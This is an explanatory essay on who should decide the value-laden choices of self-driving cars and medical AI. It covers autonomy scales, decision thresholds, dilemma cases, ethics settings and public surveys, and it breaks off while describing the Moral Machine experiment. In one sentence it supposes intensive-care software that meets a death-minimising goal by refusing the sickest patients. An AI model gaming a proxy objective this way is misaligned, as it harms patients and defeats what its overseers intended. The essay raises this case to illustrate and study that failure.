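# Who should decide how autonomous machines behave in healthcare and on the road

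## What self-driving cars and medical systems decide, and where values enter

Self-driving cars and medical AI systems make choices that drivers and clinicians used to make, such as how fast to pass a school or whether a shadow on a scan needs a second look. More data would settle some of these choices, but others are value-laden, which means facts alone cannot settle them because they trade one person's interest or one good against another. We can question a human driver about such a choice afterwards, but people usually set a machine's choice in advance, for every car or every patient at once, and it is often unclear who those people were or who should have decided.

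An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task and chooses among actions without a person approving each choice. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper by philosophers and engineers, uses a similar definition but adds that the machine runs unsupervised only "to a certain extent". That extent varies widely, and the car and medical industries have both drawn up scales for it.

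### Autonomy on the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale for cars, from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE, an association of engineers, wrote this voluntary standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The important break is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 feature controls steering and speed together, but the driver still watches the road and deals with whatever the system fails to recognise.

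From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system doesn't need this person because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes the stated conditions, so the system can drive on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage.

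These levels describe roles, and people do not always perform the role they have. According to SAE International, someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in its June 2026 statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention to the traffic. The rules it welcomed apply to full ADSs and set common safety requirements and a shared validation method for them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

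SAE avoids the word "autonomous" and calls it a misnomer in its standard. Even the most advanced automated driving system is not "self-governing", because it runs on algorithms and follows its users' commands. This matters for ethics: if the car does not govern itself, any priorities in its driving came from people or from data that people selected. The manufacturer also assigns each feature's level of driving automation. SAE says that no set of tests could establish the level conclusively, so the number records what the manufacturer intended.

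### Autonomy in the clinic

Medicine uses several scales. One with money attached is AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the American Medical Association's code set for reporting medical services, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026. It sorts software by what its output does in a patient's care. Assistive software presents relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the clinician. Augmentative software computes something new, such as a risk score, without drawing a conclusion from it. Autonomous software does draw a conclusion, and the appendix divides it further:

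- Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician accepts or rejects it.
- Level II software gives warning of an action, by an alert for example, so that a clinician has a reasonable chance to stop it.
- Level III software starts the action by itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

"Autonomous" therefore has a looser meaning in American medical billing than on the road. Level I software gives advice, and differs little in practice from the skin-cancer tool that *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data-protection law, classes as "assisting" AI. That tool labels a photographed lesion benign or malignant, and the doctor looks at both the photograph and the label before deciding. A better test of autonomy is whether the machine's choice goes ahead if a busy clinician does nothing, which it does at Levels II and III but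 not at Level I.

Most medical systems do not have that much autonomy. The panel's list of AI-classified codes has grown from one in 2021 to 43, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, but the list covers all three categories. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that people still substantially supervise the newer systems that handle several steps of care, such as triage and follow-up. In surgery, 86% of the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared are at the lowest of five autonomy levels, with the surgeon in complete control, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

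A single label can also mislead. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes describing separately what a robot can do, what the software can recommend, how far the work proceeds without input, and who sets the goals and remains accountable. This seems right, because a dexterous robot may make no morally important decisions, while software that only calculates a risk score may determine who gets a bed.

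### Ordinary choices

Values enter in ordinary driving, before anything goes wrong. SAE counts choosing a speed, and deciding whether and when to overtake, as part of the task that an automated driving system takes over. Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. To leave a wide gap, it must either wait, which delays its passengers and the traffic behind, or move out towards oncoming cars, which shifts a little risk to them. Leaving a narrow gap avoids the delay but puts the cyclist in more danger. Traffic law may set a minimum gap, but somebody has to decide how much more room the car should leave, and sensor data can't settle how much delay to other people is justified to keep a cyclist safer.

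Other choices are easier to miss. The SAE standard describes a user who asks to drive while their Level 4 car is travelling in a close, fast convoy. The system may refuse until the car has left the convoy, since a human might not manage such small gaps. Most passengers would probably agree with that, but somebody at the manufacturer still decided to put safety above the user's wish. The standard also notes that the conditions in which an automated driving system will operate may reflect revenue potential as well as technical limits, so a commercial judgement can determine which districts get the service.

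In medicine, the comparable questions are whom to screen and when to raise an alarm. A ward alarm that sounds at the faintest sign of trouble will catch more patients early, but it will also sound so often that nurses start to ignore it. Prostate screening involves a similar trade-off. Men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, generally go on to a biopsy, though only a small proportion have the high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. A statistical model can estimate each man's risk, but someone must decide how high that risk should be to justify a biopsy.

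### The decision threshold

That cut-off is a decision threshold: the probability above which a system acts. It follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. A system that holds back when the danger is real commits a miss, and one that acts when there is no danger raises a false alarm. Measure the cost of each error against the outcome that the right choice would have brought. Holding back then has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The system should act when

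p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

Rearranging for p gives

threshold = (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) used this kind of reasoning to derive two cut-offs for doctors, one for ordering a test and one for treating without testing.

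If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the risk threshold for a biopsy is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so a man with a 10% risk should have one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, get the same threshold from the number of biopsies a doctor would accept. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer accepts nine unnecessary ones for each cancer found, and so treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses a ratio of four as its example, which gives a threshold of 0.2.

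The same calculation applies to braking. Suppose an automated driving system detects a shape at the kerb that may, with probability p, be a person about to step out. Braking hard unnecessarily jolts the passengers and risks a rear-end collision, while failing to brake may kill the person. If failing to brake for a person is treated as nine times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car brakes once p passes 0.1, and nine of every ten stops made at exactly that probability are unnecessary. That ratio seems much too low when failing to brake may kill someone. But at a ratio of 999, the car brakes for a one-in-a-thousand chance and might hardly move on a busy street.

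The ratio of nine is a moral judgement. Studies can measure how often a biopsy causes an infection and how often a late diagnosis leads to death, but not how many infections equal one death. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, accept that the ratio is subjective and give the reasoning of a urologist whose own threshold is about 10%. He can imagine colleagues doing a biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%. He would not go below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies lead to infection, and he doubts that many patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%. His range of 5% to 20% corresponds to ratios from 19 to 1 down to 4 to 1. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, which tests a model for reading breast-cell samples, uses a wider range of 5% to 30%, which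 implies that a missed cancer counts between about 19 and 2.33 times as much as an unnecessary referral.

A gap of that size can change whether a piece of software is worth using. In an invented example from Vickers and colleagues, 100 men have raised antigen levels and 25 of them have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker picks out 72 men for biopsy, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. Compared with a biopsy for everyone, the marker spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy and misses three cancers. If a missed cancer counts nine times as much as an unnecessary biopsy, the three misses weigh 27 against the 25 biopsies avoided, and the marker does slightly more harm than good. If it counts four times as much, the misses weigh only 12, and the marker is clearly worth using even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

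The harm from missing a case depends on how much acting on it would have helped. Vickers and colleagues imagine a heart drug that causes serious side effects in 1% of patients, and show that if the drug becomes twice as effective, the risk threshold for giving it falls from 10% to 5%. The probabilities must also be right. If every prediction were divided by ten, the model would still rank patients just as well, but a man whose real risk is 40% would hear that it is 4% and stay away from the clinic.

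### The trolley problem

The formula adds up costs without regard to whom they fall on or how they come about. Philosophers use the trolley problem to show why that might matter. In 1967 Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the problem, and in the familiar version a bystander at a lever makes the choice. Most people say the bystander should divert the trolley. Most also say it would be wrong to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop it, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

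Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one with the best total outcome for everyone affected. On a simple count, this favours both the lever and the push. Duty-based ethics, most famously Immanuel Kant's, holds that some actions, such as using a person merely as a means, are wrong even when they would produce a better total.

In the car version of the trolley problem, the brakes fail and the ADS can either hit several pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. This is a dilemma case, an imagined situation in which every available action harms someone, and the online Moral Machine survey put many such cases to the public. Charisi and colleagues warn that solving the trolley problem is not the same as controlling how driverless cars affect traffic and society, and they doubt that the choice of theory for such crashes is the most important problem. Their doubt is reasonable,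 because the trolley's victims die with certainty, whereas an ADS works with probabilities, and it applies its braking threshold on every trip, while a true dilemma may never arise. The trolley problem is still useful for isolating the question of whether the smallest total harm is always the right aim, which also applies to the cyclist.

### Choosing values and getting machines to follow them

Value alignment means making a machine's behaviour fit human values. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston and colleagues, 2025), a review mostly about hypothetical future systems, distinguishes two parts of it. Normative alignment is choosing which values the machine should follow. Technical alignment is turning those values into specifications that the machine will actually follow.

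A system can fail in its engineering or in its values. Suppose a hospital tells its software to minimise deaths in intensive care. The software might learn to refuse the sickest patients, since deaths elsewhere are not counted. The hospital's aim was decent, but its proxy objective, the measurable quantity that stood in for what it cared about, was flawed. If a biopsy model correctly applies a threshold of 0.1 to men who would have chosen 0.05, the values are wrong, and better engineering would not help.

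Medical ethics commonly starts from four principles, which Ueda and colleagues list as beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Beneficence is the duty to do patients good, and non-maleficence the duty not to harm them. Autonomy here means the patient's right to decide about their own care, not the machine's independence. Justice requires sharing benefits and burdens fairly. These principles can conflict. One of the review's examples is a system that strongly recommends intensive treatment to prolong a dying patient's life, even though the treatment causes suffering. If the patient wants comfort care, autonomy weighs against the treatment, and so may non-maleficence. The list includes no rule for resolving such conflicts, and a machine needs an answer it can compute.

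### Patients and pedestrians

In the clinic, doctors can often avoid this difficulty by asking the patient. Vickers and colleagues say that patients should generally take part in decisions about their own care, and doctors can adjust the threshold to suit them. A father of school-age children may want a biopsy even at a very low risk of cancer, while an older man who dislikes medical procedures may prefer to wait. The two men need not agree on a threshold, and each bears the harm of a needless biopsy or a missed cancer himself.

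A braking threshold set too high endangers the pedestrian, while one set too low endangers the passengers and the driver behind. The passengers chose the car, but the pedestrian has not agreed to any risk and cannot be asked before crossing. Charisi and colleagues write that a machine's reasons for ethical behaviour come from designers, users and regulators. A pedestrian belongs to none of these groups and can hope to influence the car's behaviour only through the regulator.

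The contrast has exceptions on the medical side. An unconscious patient cannot answer, and giving one person an intensive care bed means that another does not get it. Screening programmes apply one cut-off to thousands of people without consulting each of them. When a hospital buys software with the threshold already fixed at 0.1, the supplier has made the choice for the father of school-age children before he arrives, and he has no more say than the pedestrian unless his doctor knows about the setting and overrides it.

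## Arguments over who should decide

A supplier that sets a biopsy threshold at 0.1 makes a decision that several others could claim the right to make. The patient, the medical profession, the state and the public all have an interest in it. One proposal is to give such decisions to other machines built for the purpose. The candidates are the same for cars, except that the owner replaces the patient.

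It is often unclear whom an autonomous machine acts for, which Thoma (2022) calls the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. The machine might act for the people who would otherwise have faced the choice themselves, such as drivers, or for those who control many machines at once, such as designers and regulators. These groups may want different things from the same car, because a driver thinks about a single trip while a regulator considers the combined effect of millions. Thoma also distinguishes acting for someone from being under their control. Designers could build in the values they think owners hold without letting owners change them, but the designers would then still bear most of the responsibility.

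### Makers and professions

Makers know the machine best. Their engineers know what the sensors miss at dusk, and they can test a threshold in simulation before anyone's safety depends on it. If nobody else decides how many needless stops are acceptable to save a pedestrian's life, makers still will, either by entering a value or by choosing the data that produces it.

However, engineers can't work out from a car's braking distance how long its passengers should wait behind a cyclist, and cyclists had no say in giving engineers that decision. Carmakers also have customers to please. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, expect market pressure to produce cars that put passengers first, since passengers choose which car to buy or rent.

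In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes an imagined case from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which two firms sell cars that each prevent 80 of every 100 road deaths. The remaining 20 deaths are 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians with the first firm's cars, but two passengers and 18 pedestrians with the second firm's. Buyers would flock to the second firm. A regulator who only counted deaths would see no difference between the two cars, because the total is the same.

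In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) similarly criticize the companies behind large language models, which promote alignment enthusiastically and stand to profit if one set of values becomes the worldwide standard. They argue that when engineers treat a conflict over values as a technical problem, the conflict drops out of democratic debate. This criticism is about who decides, so it would apply even if the companies had chosen good values.

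Makers may not want to decide anyway, because criminal law could treat them more harshly than drivers. Contissa and colleagues imagine a driver who can avoid hitting several pedestrians only by swerving and killing himself. If he stays on course, he can plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to escape a grave danger they did not cause. A programmer who wrote the same choice into the software months earlier was never in danger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any jurisdiction would accept a program that kills several pedestrians to save one passenger.

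All this counts against letting makers decide alone. They will still have to settle many details that regulators don't think to list, which is one reason to consider their employees' duties. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) points out that many largely anonymous people design a self-driving car, and that each may feel less responsible because so many others were involved. It argues that sharing responsibility does not remove anyone's own, and that designers and testers have professional ethical duties even when a manufacturer presses them to ignore those duties.

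A professional code gives engineers grounds for refusing an order, and it can apply across competing firms. But engineers depend on manufacturers for their jobs, and pedestrians chose neither the profession nor the company. Unlike an engineer, a doctor meets the person affected and can ask what they want.

### Users and the tunnel problem

Jason Millar's tunnel problem, set out in The Conversation, is an argument for letting users decide. A self-driving car is taking you along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

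According to the article, the tunnel case has no single right answer, so a designer who picks the same answer for every car picks it arbitrarily. For the passenger, it is an end-of-life decision, and medicine generally leaves such decisions to the person whose life is at stake. A doctor can recommend chemotherapy, but the patient decides whether to have it, under the rule of informed consent, which requires that patients understand a treatment and agree to it. On this view, a designer who settles the tunnel case in advance resembles a doctor who starts chemotherapy without asking. The article calls this "paternalism by design".

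The trouble with the analogy is that a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, while an owner who tells the car to protect its passengers is also choosing for the child. No hospital would let one patient consent to an operation on another. Thoma argues more generally that forcing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. Millar assumes that the tunnel decision belongs to the person in the car, which his critics dispute.

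The analogy does hold in one direction. An owner who is alone in the car can accept extra danger to spare other people, much as a healthy person can volunteer to donate a kidney. Consent therefore lets the owner choose between equal treatment and self-sacrifice, but it doesn't give the owner a right to shift danger onto the child. Unfortunately, shifting the danger may be the popular choice. In a poll by Millar that Bracanović cites, 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves.

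Human drivers already make this choice without the child's permission, as Millar's defenders could point out. But the law makes allowances for drivers because they have only a second or two to react, while an owner choosing a setting at home has time to deliberate.

### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues imagine an "ethical knob" with three settings that would give users this choice. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others. In egoistic mode, it always sacrifices others to save its passengers. In impartial mode, it gives every life the same weight and minimises the number of deaths. The knob is hypothetical, although Tesla's speed profiles already give drivers some say over how their cars behave.

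Three positions are enough if the car knows who will die. Since it normally has only probabilities, the lawyers also describe a knob that turns smoothly. Let x be the weight on the passenger's life and 1 − x the weight on a pedestrian's. Suppose swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and staying on course would kill the pedestrian with probability q. The car swerves when

x × p < (1 − x) × q,

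which is the same as x < q / (p + q).

In their example, the passenger sets x at 0.6, valuing their own life one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the weighted harm is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If q falls to 0.7, the weighted harm of staying on course is only 0.28, and the car drives at the pedestrian. With equal weights, it would have swerved in both cases. The model also multiplies each harm by the number of people in danger. If the first case had four passengers and two pedestrians, the totals would be 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for staying on course, so the car would no longer swerve.

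Unlike a fixed setting, the knob would let an owner change the car's behaviour when a child is on board, and people may be more willing to use a car that follows their own convictions. Responsibility would move to the passenger, who might be able to plead necessity as a driver can. The law may also excuse a driver who lets a car run into several people rather than steer it into one. Contissa and colleagues think a passenger who chose the car's behaviour in advance would lose this excuse, because staying on course would be just as deliberate as swerving. They would have the car minimise deaths when only people outside the car are in danger, whatever the knob's position.

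Extreme settings are harder to defend. If a passenger set the knob to value their own life 99 times as much as a pedestrian's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than take a 2% chance of killing its passenger, even though swerving would probably kill nobody. The lawyers expect such a setting to bring at least a higher insurance premium, and they doubt that the necessity defence would cover it. If the knob allowed an illegal choice, they would hold the manufacturer liable too, an argument they take from Lin's *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014). They leave regulators and courts to decide how much selfishness is too much, so even the best-known proposal for giving users control relies on the state to limit that control.

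### A mandatory setting

Owners might even be better off without the choice. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, as summarised by Bracanović, argue that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but if everyone is selfish, they all end up worse off than if nobody had been.

In this example, two owners each choose between a car that minimises total casualties and one that puts its own occupants first. The table shows each owner's risk of death per million trips, using invented numbers.

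| | The other car minimises casualties | The other car protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car minimises casualties** | You 2, other owner 2 | You 4, other owner 1 |
| **Your car protects itself** | You 1, other owner 4 | You 3, other owner 3 |

Choosing a self-protective car cuts your risk from two to one if the other owner chooses a casualty-minimising car, and from four to three if they choose a self-protective one. So protecting yourself is safer for you either way, and the same is true for the other owner. You both end up with a risk of three, although you would each have had a risk of two if you had both chosen casualty-minimising cars.

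A promise to be considerate wouldn't solve the problem, since each owner would still gain by breaking it. Even owners who started out generous would eventually notice that others were taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to require one setting for every car, with the rule "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" This argument answers the charge of paternalism rather well because, as Thoma notes, each owner has a reason to agree to a common rule if everyone prefers its result. She makes the same argument for mandatory fuel-efficient driving and for a coordinated driving style that prevents traffic jams.

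The argument depends on people buying the cars. Contissa and colleagues worry that many would refuse a car with a compulsory impartial setting and so lose its other safety benefits, and surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues give that worry some support. Still using invented numbers, suppose a car with a human driver carries a risk of ten per million trips. If a fraction f of owners keep their old cars because they dislike the rule, the average risk is 2 × (1 − f) + 10 × f. If more than one owner in eight refuses, the average rises above three, and letting everyone buy a self-protective car would have saved more lives. This calculation ignores how the different kinds of car affect each other, but it shows that a good rule can do harm if it puts enough people off.

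The game also leaves out anyone without a car. Pedestrians have no setting to give up in exchange for other people's restraint. Gogoll and Müller's rule protects them because it covers everyone affected, but car owners bargaining among themselves could agree to spare one another and still endanger pedestrians. This is probably the best reason to let the state decide, since it is supposed to represent pedestrians too.

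Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He thinks a personal setting lets owners use strangers merely as a means to their own survival, since nobody can presume the strangers would agree. In his view, a mandatory setting has the state do the same to whoever is outnumbered. He also considers it paternalistic because it takes the decision away from the individual, a criticism the German government's ethics commission shares. He compares a mandatory setting to a hospital that kills a healthy visitor to save five patients with the visitor's organs. People would become afraid to visit hospitals, and he expects a mandatory setting to make them afraid of the roads.

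Instead he wants cars with no rule for choosing one life over another, though he admits that a mandatory setting would lead to fewer deaths. He would leave ethics settings out even if cars without them prevented 80% of road deaths and the settings could prevent the rest.

A comparison is weak grounds for accepting so many deaths. Bracanović says he isn't trying to answer the empirical question of whether people would really be afraid. It is also difficult to build a car that makes no choice. If the engineers leave out any rule for dilemmas, the car will presumably brake and stay in its lane, and they know this when they leave it out. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) makes the same point about machines in general, that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension. Bracanović's car would still need a braking threshold and a passing distance, and his proposal doesn't settle who should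 choose them.

### Patients and doctors

Informed consent works better in the clinic than on the road, because many clinical decisions mainly affect the person who makes them. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues that medical AI must be adaptable to the patient's values. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his co-authors object to thresholds set without the patient's input.

Their concern applies even to software that only gives advice, such as the skin-cancer tool mentioned earlier. Someone has already decided how likely cancer must be before the tool calls a lesion malignant. If the tool reported a 7% chance of cancer instead, the doctor and patient could decide whether that was enough for a biopsy. Software that ranks treatments raises the same problem. If it ranks them by expected survival, it may put a gruelling course of chemotherapy first, even if the patient would rather feel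 well for a daughter's wedding.

One objection is that patients rarely think in probabilities and doctors are short of time, so most people will end up with the default. Ueda and colleagues describe a similar risk for clinicians, who can remain formally accountable while relying so heavily on a system that they approve whatever it recommends. Still, a default is much less troubling when the patient can see it and change it. Ueda and colleagues favour systems that learn a patient's goals through interaction and defer to "human clinicians or patients" when unsure about values. But a doctor and a patient can disagree, and if the choice is about the patient's own body, the patient should have the last word.

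The decision can also depend on whether the software acts for one patient or for a whole health service. Thoma shows this with attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral chooser always takes the option with the best average result, while a risk-averse one accepts a lower average for more certainty. Suppose one treatment gives every patient five more years of life, and another gives half of them 12 years and the other half nothing. The second has the higher average, six years, but a patient who gets only one try might sensibly prefer the certain five. A health service with 10,000 such patients can expect very close to 60,000 years from the second treatment, against 50,000 from the first. Thoma argues that the choice of viewpoint matters a great deal in practice, because the standard way of designing such machines makes them risk-neutral. If the software is meant to act for the patient, it should be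 able to reflect the patient's caution.

Consent has limits in medicine too. A patient with a cough might be happy to skip a tuberculosis test unless the risk of having the disease is above 20%, but patients in nearby beds would share the danger. So the hospital has to set the threshold, for the same reason that a driver shouldn't set the child's risk in the tunnel.

### Other machines

A machine built to make moral decisions would have no personal stake in the outcome. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) argues that a machine reasoning as an agent in its own right can be more objective when several people are involved than one reasoning on behalf of a single person, which tends to put that person's interests first. The drawback is that blame becomes harder to assign, since a machine "does not care for imprisonment or even disassembly". The paper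 replies that a deterministic machine needs no incentive to behave well, because it will always follow the ethical theory it is running.

But somebody has to choose the theory. Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid that choice with Delphi, a model they trained on crowd-workers' moral judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that this approach hides who is accountable. The crowd-workers can answer for their own judgements, but the model recombines those judgements into verdicts that no worker gave. If such a model were part of an autonomous system, the system's user would have little chance to contest a decision, even though European data-protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions.

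Experts don't agree on how to describe such decisions either. Some of those interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’* wondered whether a self-driving car's choice is its own or its programmers', and some thought it might come from the training data or the traffic environment. *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) allows that people can call the machine directly responsible because it caused the decision, even if its algorithm cannot answer for it. Calling the machine responsible in this sense does little to help an injured pedestrian get an explanation or compensation.

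Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who defend machine ethics in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), recommend a more modest role for machines, with people kept involved where there is no agreement on the ethics. In a clinic this is often possible, since a biopsy can usually wait a day. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, which leaves no time to consult anyone, so people have to decide beforehand how it should behave. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* adds that forbidding machines to act without consensus would lose all their benefits and do nothing to encourage the discussion that might produce a consensus.

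### Collective decisions

A collective decision could finally give pedestrians a say in how cars behave. There is also time to make one, because a town can spend months debating a car's passing distance, whereas a human driver has to choose on the spot. Bracanović objects that a majority can be wrong, as it can be about capital punishment. That's true, but voting is still defensible if it is a fairer way to settle the matter than leaving it to a carmaker.

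Seth Baum has set out three choices that someone has to make before anyone can hold such a vote: whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree with Seth Baum that all three are moral choices. They warn that collecting people's preferences only moves the moral problem elsewhere, and can hide it inside a learned model.

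In an invented example, a town has to decide how much room its driverless taxis should leave when they pass a cyclist. Out of 100 residents, 40 want one metre, 25 want one and a half, and 35, who all cycle to work, want two. Each resident prefers a distance closer to their favourite over one further away.

The result depends on whose views are counted. If the taxi company asks only its customers, and none of the 35 cyclists use taxis, then a clear majority of the people it asks (40 of 65) want one metre. But this ignores the views of the people in the most danger. The town must also decide whether to count children, who cycle but do not vote, and visitors.

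The way the town measures people's views also affects the result. A resident might answer differently when asked how long they would wait behind a bicycle than when asked how much room they would want while riding one. No wording is neutral, because each question draws attention to a different person's interests. Observing people's behavior instead is also biased, because people reveal preferences mainly about things they can buy. This can miss what pedestrians want, since they don't buy the cars that pass them.

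The last choice is how to combine the answers. If every resident is asked and the most popular answer wins, the taxis leave one metre. If the winner is the distance that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, they leave one and a half metres. That distance beats one metre by 60 votes to 40 and two metres by 65 to 35. If the people most at risk get a veto, the answer may be two metres. All three methods count the answers correctly, but they differ in how much weight they give a large group against a smaller one with more to lose.

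The town can't settle these questions by a vote, because it would need to answer them before it could hold one. Iason Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, without first settling whose morality is true. Thoma describes two ways for a government to stay neutral when reasonable people disagree. It can let each person decide within their own sphere, as a patient does about a biopsy, or it can look for common rules that everyone has reason to accept. The cyclist's case calls for a common rule, since one person's decision directly affects another's safety.

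In a well-known test of fairness, the philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know which person they will turn out to be. This test would rule out some of the options above, because hardly anyone who might turn out to be the pedestrian would allow a setting that values passengers 99 times as much as pedestrians.

Other cases remain difficult. In one example from Contissa and colleagues, a car that stays on course has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian. If it swerves, three passers-by each face a 60% chance of death. Staying on course minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 against 1.8. Leben's algorithm, which is based on Rawls's ideas, would swerve because it minimises the highest risk that any one person faces. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone behind the veil, equally likely to be any of the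 four people, would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car stayed on course and a 45% chance if it swerved. Supporters of both rules can appeal to Rawls, so a panel whose members all wanted to be fair would still have to vote on what the car should do.

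## Surveys of what the public wants

A panel voting on how self-driving cars should behave may first want to know what the public thinks. Psychologists have presented dilemmas about these cars to small paid samples of Americans and to millions of volunteers worldwide. Respondents agree on some points across all these surveys, but their answers on others change with the wording of the question.

### Cars for other people

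Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online studies of US residents between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited 1,928 participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first study, 182 people considered a car that could save ten pedestrians only by killing its passenger, and 76% (95% confidence interval 69% to 82%) thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also marked the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Their median guess for how manufacturers would actually program the cars was 70.

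The second study varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% of its 451 participants approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of people saved. Most participants therefore wanted the car's decision to depend on how many lives it would save, rather than always favor pedestrians over the passenger.

Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of casualty-minimising cars more than they wanted to buy them. In the third study, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some versions a member of their family. They still rated sacrificing the car's occupants as more moral than not. But on a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying the casualty-minimising car was 19, against 50 for a self-protective car that would kill 10 or 20 pedestrians to save the people inside. In the fourth study, 267 people divided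 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

This is the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller want the state to solve with a mandatory setting. Participants did not want that solution either. In the fifth study, 376 people rated their agreement with a law requiring the sacrifice. Their average rating was below the midpoint in every scenario, although they accepted such a law more readily for algorithms than for human drivers. In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a car with and without such regulation, and the median was 21 with it and 59 without it.

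Bonnefon and colleagues worry that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying a technology that would prevent many ordinary crashes. The loss of life from a delay could be very large if dilemmas are rare. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, that self-protective cars would kill 200, and that a casualty-minimising rule would reduce this to 190. If the rule delays the cars by one year, 800 more people die. Since the rule saves ten lives a year, it would take 80 years to make up for those deaths.

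The numbers in that example are invented, and the size of any real delay depends on whether people's answers predict what they would buy. Participants answered just after picturing the car killing them, which few people do when buying a car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion at the start of a new public issue and may not last. Disliking a government rule also doesn't show that people would rather leave the decision to manufacturers.

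In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) draw the opposite lesson from the same studies. They argue that if people won't buy the more ethical car, the government can offer incentives or even coerce them. They also oppose letting owners choose the settings, because owners would program their cars to save their families or people like themselves. Incentives might well shorten the delay, but coercion would do so only if a government were willing to make people give up the cars they already drive. The paper attaches the 76% to 2,000 responses, although the figure comes from the 182 people in the first study.

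### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) studied whether such preferences hold across the world and how they rank against each other. They opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016 and later offered it in ten languages. By December 2017, some 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

A user sees a self-driving car about to crash and clicks on one of two outcomes. In one scenario, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

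Each session has 13 cases, one of them entirely random. The other 12 consist of two cases on each of six characteristics of the victims:

- species (humans or pets)
- number
- age
- gender
- physical fitness
- social status

In each of these cases, the website also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve to save a given group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These three bring the total to nine factors and about 26 million possible cases, far too many for an ordinary survey.

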